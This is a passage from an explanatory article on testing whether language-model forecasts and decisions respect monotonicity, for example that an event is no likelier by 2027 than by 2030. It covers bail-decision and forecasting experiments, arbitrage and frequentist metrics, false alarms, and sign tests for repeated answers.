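Both have a magnitude of 0.05, but the first contains a fall of one climber and the second a fall of 4,999, so at least one forecast in the second is wrong by about 2,500 or more. Ranks have the advantage of putting seconds, metres and people on one scale, but a tester who wants to know how wrong the forecasts must be should also report the largest fall.

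### What the two models did

| Model | Temperature | Strong violations | Mean violation magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 42% | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 26% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 16% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.11 |

At temperature 0, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 21 of the 50 questions and GPT-4 on 8. Unless some of these were constant sequences, these counts are lower bounds on the number of non-monotone sequences. The full number can't be worked out from the means, because ties raise them and a few severe violations can produce the same mean as many slight ones.

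Five forecasts in random order would have a mean violation magnitude of 0.5 and would count as a strong violation about 83% of the time. Both models did much better, so most of their forecasts must have followed the right general trend.

Fluri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was clearly more consistent. If we treat the two models' results as independent, a gap as large as 21 to 8 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker at temperature 0.5, where the gap was 13 to 6 and would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

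GPT-3.5-turbo's strong violations fell from 21 to 13 at the higher temperature, even though a higher temperature makes answers more random. This may be because the experimenters also took the median of six answers instead of three, and a median of more answers varies less. The drop could also be chance, and Fluri and colleagues don't consider the effect of temperature significant.

Random variation probably doesn't explain all the reversals. For a few questions, Fluri and colleagues plotted the spread of GPT-4's six answers for each year. In at least one case, no monotone line could pass through all the spreads.

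They also tried changing the prompt to make the models more consistent, but only on checks that involve probabilities. For quantities, an obvious change would be to ask about all five years at once, which would probably remove many reversals because the model could see its earlier answers while writing the later ones. This would not help a user who asks about 2032 today and 2036 next week.

### The bail test

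Bail decisions are hard to grade because only one of the possible outcomes ever becomes known (*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, 2026). If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out what the suspect would have done if released.

Fluri and colleagues therefore checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions were consistent with the order of the criminal records described earlier, using 1,560 suspects and ten altered versions of each. The prompt gave only the suspect's sex, age, charge and criminal record. They told the model to reason only from this information and to finish with yes or no. The model sometimes gave neither answer, and they counted these responses as "undecided".

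At temperature 0, they found violations in 78 of the 1,560 cases, or 5%. The main text of the paper describes all 78 as cases where the model had denied bail and changed its decision when the record got worse. The appendix uses a broader definition, which covers any move in the wrong direction:

| Change in the decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| From refusal to release on a worse record | 3 |
| From release to refusal on a better record | 7 |
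| To or from "undecided", in the wrong direction | 68 |

Most of the 5% depends on ranking "undecided" between release and refusal. Only ten cases, or 0.6%, flipped between those two decisions, though Fluri and colleagues consider even one such case unacceptable in a real court.

A case counts as one failure even if several of its ten altered versions fail. The 1,560 cases involve 15,600 comparisons, so the failure rate per comparison could be as low as 0.5%. At temperature 0.5, the number of failing cases fell to 21, including two outright flips. Fluri and colleagues also tried the question used in earlier studies, whether the person would commit another crime within two years, and saw similar inconsistencies.

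### Few features or coarse answers?

Fluri and colleagues think the bail test produced fewer violations than the forecasts because its inputs have few features. This lets the model apply a simple rule, and simple rules tend to be consistent. For example, "refuse bail to anyone with more than three prior crimes" is monotone in prior crimes, whether or not it is a good rule.

Results from a later model give some support for this. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged which defendants were most likely to reoffend. Its explanations tended to put past arrests and convictions ahead of other factors, and its judgements correlated more strongly with prior history than with anything else. Prior history didn't predict reoffending in that dataset, so a model could have followed such a rule consistently and still been wrong.

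However, a short list of features doesn't guarantee monotonicity. The small neural network in the Nomos experiments was trained on the same ProPublica data, and adding misdemeanours lowered its predicted risk in at least 12% of tests. Violations also occurred in tests of the Transplant Benefit Score, which the UK introduced in 2018 to help decide who receives a donated liver. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tested the score on 1,000 patients without cancer to see whether it would predict longer survival if they developed cancer. Among patients aged 40 to 59, the rate of such violations was around 10% under one of the models used in the test and over 50% under the others.

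The number of features also doesn't distinguish the two experiments very well. Only the year changed within each forecasting sequence, while a bail record could change in two ways at once. A more important difference may be that the bail prompt contained all the facts the model was supposed to use. To forecast a record, the model had to recall the current record and estimate how fast it was improving, and it could do this differently each time.

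A rival explanation is that bail decisions are too coarse to reveal most inconsistencies. If a tester asked only whether the sprint record would be under 9.48 s, the forecasts from the worked example (9.55, 9.50, 9.52, 9.45 and 9.40) would give the answers no, no, no, yes and yes, which is a monotone sequence. The reversal would appear only if the cut-off were above 9.50 s and no higher than 9.52 s. Similarly, a model's assessment of a suspect could shift in the wrong direction many times without changing the decision. If the model refused bail to nearly everyone, there would be even fewer violations to find.

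Fluri and colleagues write in their post that inconsistency is easier to show and measure when a task allows widely varied answers. They suggest asking for a quantity that governs the decision instead of the decision itself, such as a chess engine's estimated chance of winning instead of its chosen move.

In hiring, for example, a language model may change a résumé's score without changing its recommendation on whether to shortlist the applicant, according to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026). For one software job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé a mean score of 72.0 out of 100 over 20 calls. The mean fell to 59.5 after the testers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 after they added three preferred ones. Both changes were in the right direction, but a change of the same size in the wrong direction could also have left the recommendation unchanged.

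Asking GPT-3.5-turbo to score the same bail cases from 0 to 100 would have helped to separate the two explanations. Few violations would have favoured the simple-rules explanation, while a sharp increase would have suggested that the yes-or-no format was hiding them. Without that test, the experiment doesn't show that language models are more consistent about bail than about the future. The published rates aren't directly comparable either, since the 5% includes every violation and the 42% only strong ones.

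### Later models

No one appears to have published a repeat of either test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 rates are not estimates for current models, which may do much better. When Paleka and colleagues built their larger set of consistency checks in 2024, they mentioned monotonicity in numerical forecasts only as a possible addition to their ten rules.

Some later work covers related tasks. *QuantSightBench* (2026) scores numerical forecasts by how often the ranges that models give contain the true value. This requires knowing the true values, and a good score on separate questions doesn't show that a model's forecasts for successive years are in order. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports monotonicity violations by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4, but in probabilities rather than dated quantities.

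The closest later evidence on ordered case facts is the hiring example above, which covers one model's mean scores for one job and doesn't give a rate of violations. *SANE* (2026) generates tests for language models that grade texts, and some of these tests require a score to move in a particular direction. Adding relevant detail to a text should lower its concision score, but should raise its coverage score if the detail was missing. These tests order texts by their meaning, so they are closer to the hotel reviews than to a count of prior crimes.

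Anyone who repeats the bail test will also have to decide how to handle refusals. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) includes a response in which GPT-4o declined to predict whether a defendant charged with drug possession, with two prior convictions, would reoffend. The response requested more context, such as the nature of the earlier crimes. If testers count such responses as "undecided", undecided responses could dominate the results, as they did in 68 of the 78 cases in 2023. Discarding them may leave only the cases that are easy for the model to decide.

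## Probability forecasts for nested deadlines and thresholds

When a forecaster gives probabilities instead of quantities, the required order usually comes from nested events, where each event implies the next, like the deadlines and death tolls discussed earlier. The narrower event implies the wider one. For example, a win by at least 5 points is narrower than a win by at least 1.

The probability of the wider event is the probability of the narrower one plus that of whatever else the wider one covers:

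P(by 2030) = P(by 2027) + P(from 2028 to 2030).

The probability of an event by 2030 equals its probability by 2027 plus the probability that it first happens between those deadlines. The second probability can't be negative, so "by 2027" can't be likelier than "by 2030". The same applies to thresholds. If a model gives 40% to a win by at least 5 points and 35% to a win by at least 1, its forecasts imply a probability of −5% for a win by 1 to 4 points. Whenever a forecast falls from one deadline to the next, it implies a negative probability for the period between them. The check detects only negative values. A model that gives 30% for 2027 and 31% for 2030 passes, even if 1% is far too low for the three years in between.

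Whether a higher threshold makes an event narrower depends on the wording. "At least 75%" is narrower than "at least 70%", but "below $140" is narrower than "below $150", because a share price that closes below $140 has also closed below $150. A tester who sorts questions by their numbers alone will get one of these two cases backwards.

### Turning a reversal into a sure gain

*From Prompts to Posteriors* asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate chats, how much of the Donbass region in eastern Ukraine Russia would control at the end of October 2026. The model gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of the region, and an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. These answers imply a probability of −20% that Russia would control at least 70% but less than 75%.

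A trader could profit from these answers without knowing anything about the war. Suppose the trader can buy or sell contracts at the model's probabilities, and each contract pays $1 if its event happens. The trader buys the "at least 70%" contract for $0.60 and sells the "at least 75%" contract for $0.80.

| Share under Russian control | Gain on "at least 70%" | Gain on "at least 75%" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
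| Below 70% | −$0.60 | +$0.80 | $0.20 |
| 70% to below 75% | +$0.40 | +$0.80 | $1.20 |
| 75% or more | +$0.40 | −$0.20 | $0.20 |

The trader gains at least $0.20 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the argument that incoherent probabilities expose a person to one goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926.

If the model had swapped its two forecasts, giving 80% for "at least 70%" and 60% for "at least 75%", no sure gain would exist. Those forecasts imply probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60% for the three rows of the table. Under these probabilities, each contract's average payoff equals its price, so any combination of the two has an average gain of zero. A combination that made money in all three rows would have a positive average gain.

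The argument assumes that the model treats its probabilities as fair prices. A chatbot that only answers questions has no money to lose, but a company that used its answers to quote prices on a betting exchange could lose money. The reversal matters even without betting because, as with the sprint records, the two errors must add up to at least the size of the reversal, here 20 percentage points. At least one forecast is therefore off by at least 10 points.

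### The arbitrage metric

If the model's prices stay fixed, the trader can make an unlimited profit from any reversal, whether it is one point or fifty, by buying more contracts. For this reason, the Donbass experimenters recorded only whether a violation occurred.

Paleka and colleagues wanted to know how bad each violation was, so they used a market maker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to b gains

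- log(b/a) dollars if the event happens, and
- log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) dollars if it doesn't,

where log is the natural logarithm. One of the two is always a loss, so moving a single price is a gamble. If the forecasts contradict each other, however, the trader can move several prices at once and profit in every outcome. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee.

For nested events, the check is the Consequence rule described earlier. Write p for the forecast of the narrower event and q for the forecast of the wider one. If p ≤ q, the metric is zero. If p > q, let the trader move both prices to the same value r. The profit is then

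- log(r/p) + log(r/q) if both events happen,
- log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) + log((1 − r)/(1 − q)) if neither happens, and
- log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) + log(r/q) if only the wider one happens.

To guarantee as much as possible, the trader makes the first two profits equal. This requires

r/(1 − r) = √( pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)) ),

which puts r between q and p. Substituting this value back into either expression gives

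profit = −2 log( √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ).

If only the wider event happens, the trader earns more than this. Lowering the narrower event's price from p to r pays off because that event didn't happen, and raising the wider event's price from q to r pays off because that event did. This outcome therefore never limits the guarantee. Setting two different prices can't raise the guarantee either, because replacing them with their average increases the profit whether both events happen or neither does.

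In their appendix, Paleka and colleagues derive the same formula for two questions that mean the same thing, where the third outcome can't occur. In their example, forecasts of 70% and 40% for one event allow a guaranteed profit of 0.095 at a common price of 55.5%. They calculate the metric for nested events numerically, but by the argument above, the formula also applies to those events whenever the forecasts are in the wrong order.

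For the Donbass pair, p = 0.8 and q = 0.6. The trader moves both prices to about 71% and makes these profits:

| Share under Russian control | Profit on "at least 70%" | Profit on "at least 75%" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | −0.322 | +0.371 | 0.049 |
| 70% to below 75% | +0.168 | +0.371 | 0.540 |
| 75% or more | +0.168 | −0.119 | 0.049 |

The guaranteed profit is about $0.049. It is smaller than the earlier $0.20 because the prices move against the trader during the trade.

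### How large a reversal counts as a failure

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. They argue that no real forecaster is perfectly consistent, and that an election model can still have value if it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They chose the threshold to match a forecaster who gives the two main US parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same presidential election, a total of 110%. Assigning 60% to the narrower event in a nested pair and 50% to the wider one gives the same profit, about 0.0102, so it just fails the check.

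The size of reversal needed for a failure depends on how likely the events are:

| Forecast for the wider event | Lowest failing forecast for the narrower event, in whole percentages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 96% |

The metric allows a smaller gap in percentage points near 0% and 100% than in the middle, but it still allows a large proportional gap between forecasts of unlikely events. If a model gives a 3% chance of war by 2027 and a 1% chance by 2030, the guaranteed profit is about 0.005 and the pair passes. An insurer who set premiums from these forecasts would charge three times as much for cover until 2027 as for cover until 2030, although the longer cover includes the shorter. A tester who cares about rare disasters should therefore also report whether the two forecasts are in the right order, or the ratio between them.

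### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues also use a metric based on hypothesis testing. They imagine a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports the share of simulations in which an event occurs. The reported share is unbiased but varies by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n if the true probability is p.

Suppose the forecaster runs separate simulations for the two questions. The variance of the difference between its answers is then the sum of the two variances. The metric divides the size of the reversal by the square root of this sum, leaving out n:

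v = (p − q) / √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001 ) if p > q, and 0 otherwise.

The added 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are certain. A pair fails if v exceeds 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster with n = 400 simulations.

| Narrower | Wider | Guaranteed profit | Frequentist metric | Standard deviations at n = 400 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
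| 80% | 60% | 0.049 | 0.316 | 6.3 | fails |
| 60% | 50% | 0.010 | 0.143 | 2.9 | fails |
| 3% | 1% | 0.005 | 0.100 | 2.0 | passes |

The two metrics agree on all three pairs, as Paleka and colleagues intended when they chose the threshold.

The choice of 400 simulations sets how strict the test is. It doesn't estimate how much any real model's answers vary, so a model can fail the test without its reversal being statistically significant. To test for significance, a tester would have to ask the model each question many times, as in the earlier example with 25 answers per year.

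Suppose the imaginary forecaster runs 400 separate simulations for each question, and the true probabilities are 50% for the narrower event and 52% for the wider one. Its answers will be in the wrong order about 29% of the time, but the reversal will exceed the tolerance less than once in a thousand times. An experiment that counts every reversal will therefore report many more violations than one that uses this tolerance, even for the same model.

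The reversals would disappear if the forecaster used the same 400 simulations for both questions. Every simulated future in which the event happens by 2027 would also count towards 2030, so the share for 2030 could not be lower.

### Failure rates for pairs of questions

Paleka and colleagues built nested pairs from existing forecasting questions. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a second question whose answer must be yes if the first answer is yes, and another call to a language model checked that this held. An accepted pair might ask whether an epidemic will exceed 15 cases per 100,000 people and whether it will exceed 10. Each model being tested then received the two questions separately.

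The base questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, news articles from the summer of 2024, and a set that GPT-4o wrote about events up to 2028. The table gives the share of nested pairs that failed. The last column shows how often the same model failed when the two questions meant the same thing, so the answers should have been equal.

| Model | Source of questions | Nested pairs, arbitrage | Nested pairs, frequentist | Same meaning, arbitrage |
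|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | forecasting sites | 27% | 29% | 56% |
| o1-mini | news articles | 18% | 19% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | news articles | 10% | – | 27% |
| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | events up to 2028 | 7% | 8% | 37% |

OpenAI built o1-mini to reason at length before answering, yet on the news questions it failed almost twice as often as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate, 7%, but it answered a different set of questions, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the others. All of these models date from 2024.

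o1-mini failed many pairs by a wide margin. Its guaranteed profit averaged 0.03 across all the forecasting-site pairs, including those that passed. Passing pairs contribute less than 0.01 each, so the failing pairs must have averaged at least 0.065, more than the Donbass pair's value. A few extreme pairs could account for much of this, since the metric grows quickly near 0% and 100%.

The last column suggests that a model may be able to apply the rule for nested events and still break it sometimes because its answers change with the wording. If a model made no distinction between the narrower and the wider event, and its answers varied with the wording, it would rank the narrower event higher in about half the cases where its answers differed. It would therefore fail on nested pairs about half as often as on pairs with the same meaning. On the forecasting-site questions, o1-mini came very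 close to this ratio, failing on 27% of nested pairs and 56% of pairs with the same meaning. GPT-4o failed on 7% and 37%, a ratio well below half, so it must usually have rated the wider event as likelier. The comparison is rough because the two checks used different pairs of questions.

Paleka and colleagues connect monotonicity checks with scope insensitivity, a bias in which people's probability estimates respond too little to the size of an outcome. A model with this bias would give nearly the same probability to every threshold, so small variations between answers could put those probabilities in the wrong order.

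### Six thresholds, in separate chats and in one

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests whether the order improves when the model can see its earlier answers. The experimenters took ten questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, and wrote six versions of each, one for each threshold. Besides the Donbass, the questions covered Nvidia's share price, the price of Bitcoin, attendance at baseball games and the critics' score of a Spider-Man film. A series counted as a violation if any of its forecasts was out of order, however slightly.

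Three models answered the questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro at a low reasoning setting, Gemma 4 (31B) with its reasoning mode on, and Qwen 2.5 (32B), an older model without a reasoning mode. The experimenters prompted them for a single number between 0 and 1. In one condition, each question was put in a new chat. In the other, each series of questions was asked one after another in a single chat, so the earlier questions and answers remained visible.

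They also tested ten pairs of questions with the same meaning and ten pairs in which one event was the negation of the other. In separate chats, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and test. In a single chat, the rates dropped markedly for all three models. Gemini had violations in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. These totals cover all three tests, so at most three of Gemini's ten threshold series and one of Gemma's were out of order.

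The paper lists examples from the separate chats. The last column applies the arbitrage formula to them:

| Model | Narrower event | Wider event | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia holds at least 75% of Donbass: 80% | at least 70%: 60% | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nvidia closes below $140: 90% | below $150: 80% | 0.020 |
| Gemma 4 | Russia holds at least 75% of Donbass: 80% | at least 70%: 70% | 0.013 |
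| Gemma 4 | Nvidia closes below $140: 80% | below $150: 70% | 0.013 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Nvidia closes below $130: 60% | below $140: 30% | 0.095 |

All five would also fail under the more tolerant threshold of 0.01. The experimenters presumably chose them because they are clear, so they don't show how large a typical violation was.

Gemini and Gemma got both the Donbass and the Nvidia questions wrong in the same way, possibly because a question's threshold hints at the current value. People tend to ask about values that are in some doubt, so a question about 75% of the Donbass may suggest that Russia already controls close to that much. A model that doesn't know the current figure could then estimate a higher share when the question names a higher threshold. Nobody has tested this explanation on these questions. A tester could state the current figure in the prompt and check whether the reversals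 become rarer.

Gemini and Gemma both used reasoning and still produced reversals across chats. The experiment can't show whether reasoning reduced them, because Qwen, which has no reasoning mode, also differs from the other two models in age and design, and the experimenters did not test the same model with reasoning on and off.

With only ten series per model, the rates are also imprecise. If a model fails five series out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 19% to 81%. The fall in the rates from separate chats to a single chat is more convincing than any one rate, because it appeared in all three models and all three kinds of test.

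### Why the rates differ so much

Both experiments asked related questions separately, but Paleka and colleagues found failure rates of 7% to 27%, while the rates in *From Prompts to Posteriors* were mostly above 50%. The newer models are not necessarily worse, because two differences between the tests could account for the whole gap. First, a series of six thresholds has five neighbouring pairs, and one reversal fails the whole series. If each pair had a 15% chance of being reversed, independently of the others, 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, of the series would fail. Second, the 2026 experiment counted even small reversals as failures.

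Results look much better on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from a live prediction market. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) report that most of the language models they tested handled nested markets correctly, and describe this ability as largely mature. The benchmark groups related yes-or-no markets under one event, such as a basketball game with separate markets for a win by at least 1 point and a win by at least 5. The 2025 dataset contained 72,136 markets across 1,367 events, or about 53 per event.

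The way the models received the questions may explain much of the difference between the good results from Prophet Arena and the poor results from separate chats. In Prophet Arena, each model gets an event with background information and forecasts every market in it, apparently in a single response. It can therefore see the related questions together, as in the single-chat condition. *From Prompts to Posteriors* provides better evidence for this explanation because it compared single and separate chats using the same models and questions.

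Prophet Arena also differs in that the background information it gives models normally includes news reports and the latest market prices. Traders should soon correct a reversed pair of prices, because it offers the sure gain described above, unless the difference is too small to cover trading fees. A model could therefore put its forecasts in the right order by staying close to the prices, without applying any rule about nested events. Yang and colleagues compared the accuracy of forecasts with and without prices and news. Comparing the consistency of forecasts for nested markets in the same way would show how much of it comes from the prices.

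### What consistency within a chat means

*From Prompts to Posteriors* interprets the drop in violations as a sign that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs shared across chats. Using separate chats is like having the imaginary forecaster with 400 simulations run new ones for every question, while a single chat lets the model reuse what it has already worked out.

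In the single-chat condition, the thresholds came in order, so each question was slightly narrower than the one before. To pass, a model only had to give a number no higher than its last answer. Repeating the same number six times would also have worked. The result therefore shows that the models can keep a list of numbers in order, but it doesn't show that the numbers reflect a stable view of the future.

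Suppose a chat began with the question about 70% of the Donbass and Gemini answered 60%, as it did in a separate chat. To be consistent, it would have to answer 60% or less to the question about 75%. If another chat began with the question about 75% and Gemini answered 80%, it would have to answer at least 80% to the question about 70%. Each chat would pass the check, but the two chats would disagree by at least 20 percentage points on both questions.

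A tester can check for this by asking the questions in ascending order in one chat and in descending order in another, then comparing the answers. Shuffling the thresholds, or placing unrelated questions between them, would also make it harder for a model to pass by adjusting its previous answer.

Which condition matters more depends on how people use the forecasts. An analyst who wants a curve of probabilities for the next ten years can ask for all of them in one chat, which the evidence suggests will remove most reversals. A company whose staff ask about 2027 in one chat and 2030 in another is working under the condition that produced the high violation rates. If it uses both answers to plan, it may prepare for an event to happen by 2027 while giving the same event a lower probability of happening by 2030.

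## False alarms and empty passes

The official men's 100 m record has gone up as well as down. In August 1987, Ben Johnson ran 9.83 s in Rome and broke Calvin Smith's record of 9.93 s. Johnson ran 9.79 s at the Seoul Olympics a year later, but he failed a drug test and lost that time within days. In 1989, after he admitted using steroids, the sport's governing body annulled his 1987 time too. The record rose to 9.92 s, which Carl Lewis had run behind Johnson in Seoul.

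A model that had correctly predicted all this in early 1987 would have failed a monotonicity check. A violation proves an error only if the rule is true and the inputs are in the order the tester assumed.

### Rules that sometimes fail

Whether the record can rise depends on how the question defines it. The table gives the true answers (in seconds) to three versions.

| Question | End of 1986 | End of 1987 | End of 1988 | End of 1990 |
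|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official record as it stood on that date | 9.93 | 9.83 | 9.83 | 9.92 |
| Fastest time run by that date that still counts today | 9.93 | 9.93 | 9.92 | 9.92 |
| Fastest time run by that date with a legal tailwind, disqualified or not | 9.93 | 9.83 | 9.79 | 9.79 |

Only the first version allows the record time to rise. In the other two, a later date can only add eligible races, which can't make the fastest time slower. Fluri and colleagues asked what the record will be "by the year 2025", which could mean any of the three. A tester who wants a violation to prove inconsistency could add "counting only times still recognised on 1 January 2045" to the question.

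A rising forecast is suspicious even under the first version. Suppose the record is 9.50 s, the next-best eligible time is 9.60 s, and annulment is the only possible change. A forecast of the mean would rise by 0.05 s only if the chance of annulment were 50%. A forecast of the median wouldn't rise at all unless that chance were at least 50%.

Other plausible rules are true over only part of their range. Because old people die at higher rates than young adults, an insurer might require that the predicted risk of death never fall with age. But the risk is high at birth, falls until around age ten and then climbs. An accurate model gives a newborn a higher risk than a ten-year-old, and the check would report this as a fault. The tester could avoid this false alarm by applying the check only when both ages are at least 30.

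Treatment can also reverse the relation between a symptom and the risk of death. Suppose a hospital sends everyone with a dangerous symptom to intensive care, and they die at a lower rate than patients without it. An accurate model of deaths must then assign a lower risk to patients with the symptom. The rule that the symptom raises the risk is true for untreated patients, but the model predicts outcomes for patients who are treated.

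Fluri and colleagues also warn that their method doesn't suit forecasts that influence what they predict. Suppose depositors trust a model's forecasts about their bank. A forecast of a 90% chance of failure could start a run that makes failure 90% likely, while a forecast of 10% could keep depositors calm and prove accurate too. The model might then give a 90% chance of failure by March and a 10% chance by June, and either forecast would be accurate if published alone.

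### Inputs in the wrong order

A true rule still produces false alarms if the tester gets the order of the inputs wrong. Forecasting questions usually have a short title and a longer text that defines what counts as a yes, and the two may not match. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, the title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but the criteria include landings up to 31 December 2030.

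Suppose a tester pairs this question with one about a landing by 30 June 2030. This question has the earlier deadline according to the titles but the later one according to the criteria. A model that follows the criteria and answers 6% to this question and 5% to the other is consistent, but a check based on the titles reports a reversal, because the question with the earlier deadline should not have the higher probability.

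Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen their questions for precise criteria, agreement between title and text, and a subject in the real world. Of more than 500 questions from forecasting sites, 242 passed. They refined the screening using changes to questions that human reviewers suggested. A later model call checked the logic of each group of questions and was meant to reject, for example, a "negation" whose criteria were not the opposite of the original's. They calculated the resolution dates by rule, not with the language model. These steps should remove many faulty pairs, but GPT-4o also wrote many of the questions, so it could miss the same ambiguity when writing a question and again when screening it.

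Fluri and colleagues checked their generated questions by hand and acknowledge they may have missed some faulty ones. One of their examples appears to be faulty. The original question asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, and one of its three paraphrases asks about at least 100 "casualties". Military casualties normally include the wounded, so the paraphrase describes a wider event. A model should give it at least as high a probability as the original, but the check requires the two probabilities to be equal.

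A tester can check a nested pair by looking for a possible future in which the narrower event happens and the wider one doesn't. For the Mars pair, a landing in October 2030 would be such a future, so the assumed order is wrong. Mistakes are less likely if the tester writes the criteria once and changes only a date or a number, as in the questions about successive years.

Some violations are real errors but reveal a different fault from the one the tester was testing for. Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's largest negation violations occurred because the model overlooked the word "not" or reported the probability of the opposite event. These errors show that the model misread the question, but they provide little evidence about what it expects to happen.

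### An audit of reported violations

Cho and colleagues checked reported violations by hand, taking three at random from each combination of model, task and relation and dividing them among three people. About 62% were real faults. The number of violations is 937 in the paper's introduction but 967 in its results. Terragni (2026) gives 937 in *From Untestable to Testable*, a magazine column about the same experiments.

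Every combination contributed about the same number of violations, although some relations produced far more than others. The 62% is therefore an average over kinds of test, not the share of all reported violations that were real.

Only three of the 36 relations that Cho and colleagues tested required the output to move in a particular direction, as a monotonicity check does. Replacing full stops with exclamation marks, adding emphatic adverbs, or putting nouns and adjectives in capitals should each make the predicted sentiment stronger. These three relations accounted for fewer than 2% of the tests and failed in 13%, 14% and 21% of cases respectively. Cho and colleagues list the relation with capitals among those with many failures and few false alarms.

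The most common cause of the false alarms was a change to the input that altered too much or too little. For example, a program that was supposed to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which made the question hard to understand. The same problem can affect any monotonicity check that orders texts by meaning.

Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because the software treated equivalent replies, such as "unknown" and a similar phrase, as different. In the task of identifying how two things named in a text are related, 24% arose because more than one answer can be right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Monotonicity checks on numbers mostly avoid these problems, because a program can determine which of two numbers is larger.

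The share of alarms that are real also depends on the quality of the model. Suppose 1% of a tester's pairs are faulty and raise an alarm even when the model answers correctly. About 91% of the alarms are real for a model that reverses 10% of the sound pairs, but only about 33% are real for a better model that reverses 0.5% of them. Fluri and colleagues expect testers of stronger models to accept less certain rules so that they can find rarer faults. People or trusted models would then have to examine each reported violation.

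False alarms matter less when a tester compares two versions of a system. Terragni recommends running the same tests whenever the model or the prompt changes and watching for a shift in the failure rate. If the faulty pairs trigger about the same number of alarms in both versions, those alarms have little effect on the difference between the two failure rates.

### Answers that vary between runs

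Some inconsistencies come from random variation in a model's answers. To find out how many, Fluri and colleagues ran a control for their paraphrase test. In the test, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question in four wordings and counted a strong violation if the highest and lowest probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points. In the control, they asked each question four times in the same wording. At temperature 0, about 31% of questions had strong violations in the test and 6% in the control, so random variation could account for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

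This result doesn't carry over directly to monotonicity. The forecasts for two neighbouring years may be close enough for a small random error to reverse their order. Repeating the question is also a poor control for the rank-based measure used for sequences of forecasts. Five slightly different answers to the same question come out in random order, and the measure usually counts this as a strong violation, even if the answers differ by only a hundredth of a second. A better control compares the size of the reversals between years with the spread of repeated answers for the same year.

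Fluri and colleagues found that both GPT models often gave probabilities in multiples of 5%. Rounding both probabilities in a nested pair to the nearest 5% can make them equal but can't reverse their order. If the model rounds only one of them, the order can reverse, but by at most 2.5 points.

A sign test can check whether a model usually reverses a particular pair. The tester asks both questions n times in separate chats, matches the answers at random, and drops ties. If a reversal is no more likely than the correct order, the number of reversals should be no higher than the number of heads expected from tossing a fair coin once per remaining pair, apart from chance variation.

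Suppose a tester asks a model in 20 rounds how likely an event is by 2027 and by 2030. The answers tie in 3 rounds, are in the right order in 4 and are reversed in 13. If both orders were equally likely, the chance of at least 13 reversals in the 17 rounds without ties would be about 2.5%, so this is fairly strong evidence that the model tends to reverse the pair.

The table shows how many reversals are needed to bring that chance below 5%. The last column gives the probability of reaching that number if the model reverses the pair in 70% of rounds without ties.

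| Rounds without ties | Reversals needed | Chance with a fair coin | Chance of detecting a 70% tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 17% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 42% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.2% | 86% |

With ten rounds or fewer, the test usually misses even this strong tendency. It also ignores the size of each reversal, so it can give a different result from the comparison of means described earlier. If the 13 reversals were 1 point each and the answers in the 4 correctly ordered rounds differed by 40 points each, the average answers would be in the right order.

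Testing many pairs increases the risk of a false alarm. If a model reversed every pair half the time, a test that flagged pairs with 15 or more reversals would produce about four false alarms across 200 pairs with 20 untied rounds each. Raising the threshold to 18 would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

Repeating a test helps only with random variation. When Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failing tests nine more times, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. But in the sample they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty input changes failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. A violation that persists may therefore still be a false alarm caused by a badly constructed pair.

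### Forecasts made on different days

A forecast can involve two dates: the day it is made and the deadline it refers to. The monotonicity rule applies to forecasts made on the same day for different deadlines, but not to forecasts made on different days for the same deadline, because new information may arrive in between.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in any year in which it hasn't happened yet. A well-informed forecaster would give these probabilities:

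| Forecast made in | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10% | 19% | 27% | 34% | 41% |
| January 2028, if it has not happened | 0% | 10% | 19% | 27% | 34% |
| January 2028, if it has happened | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

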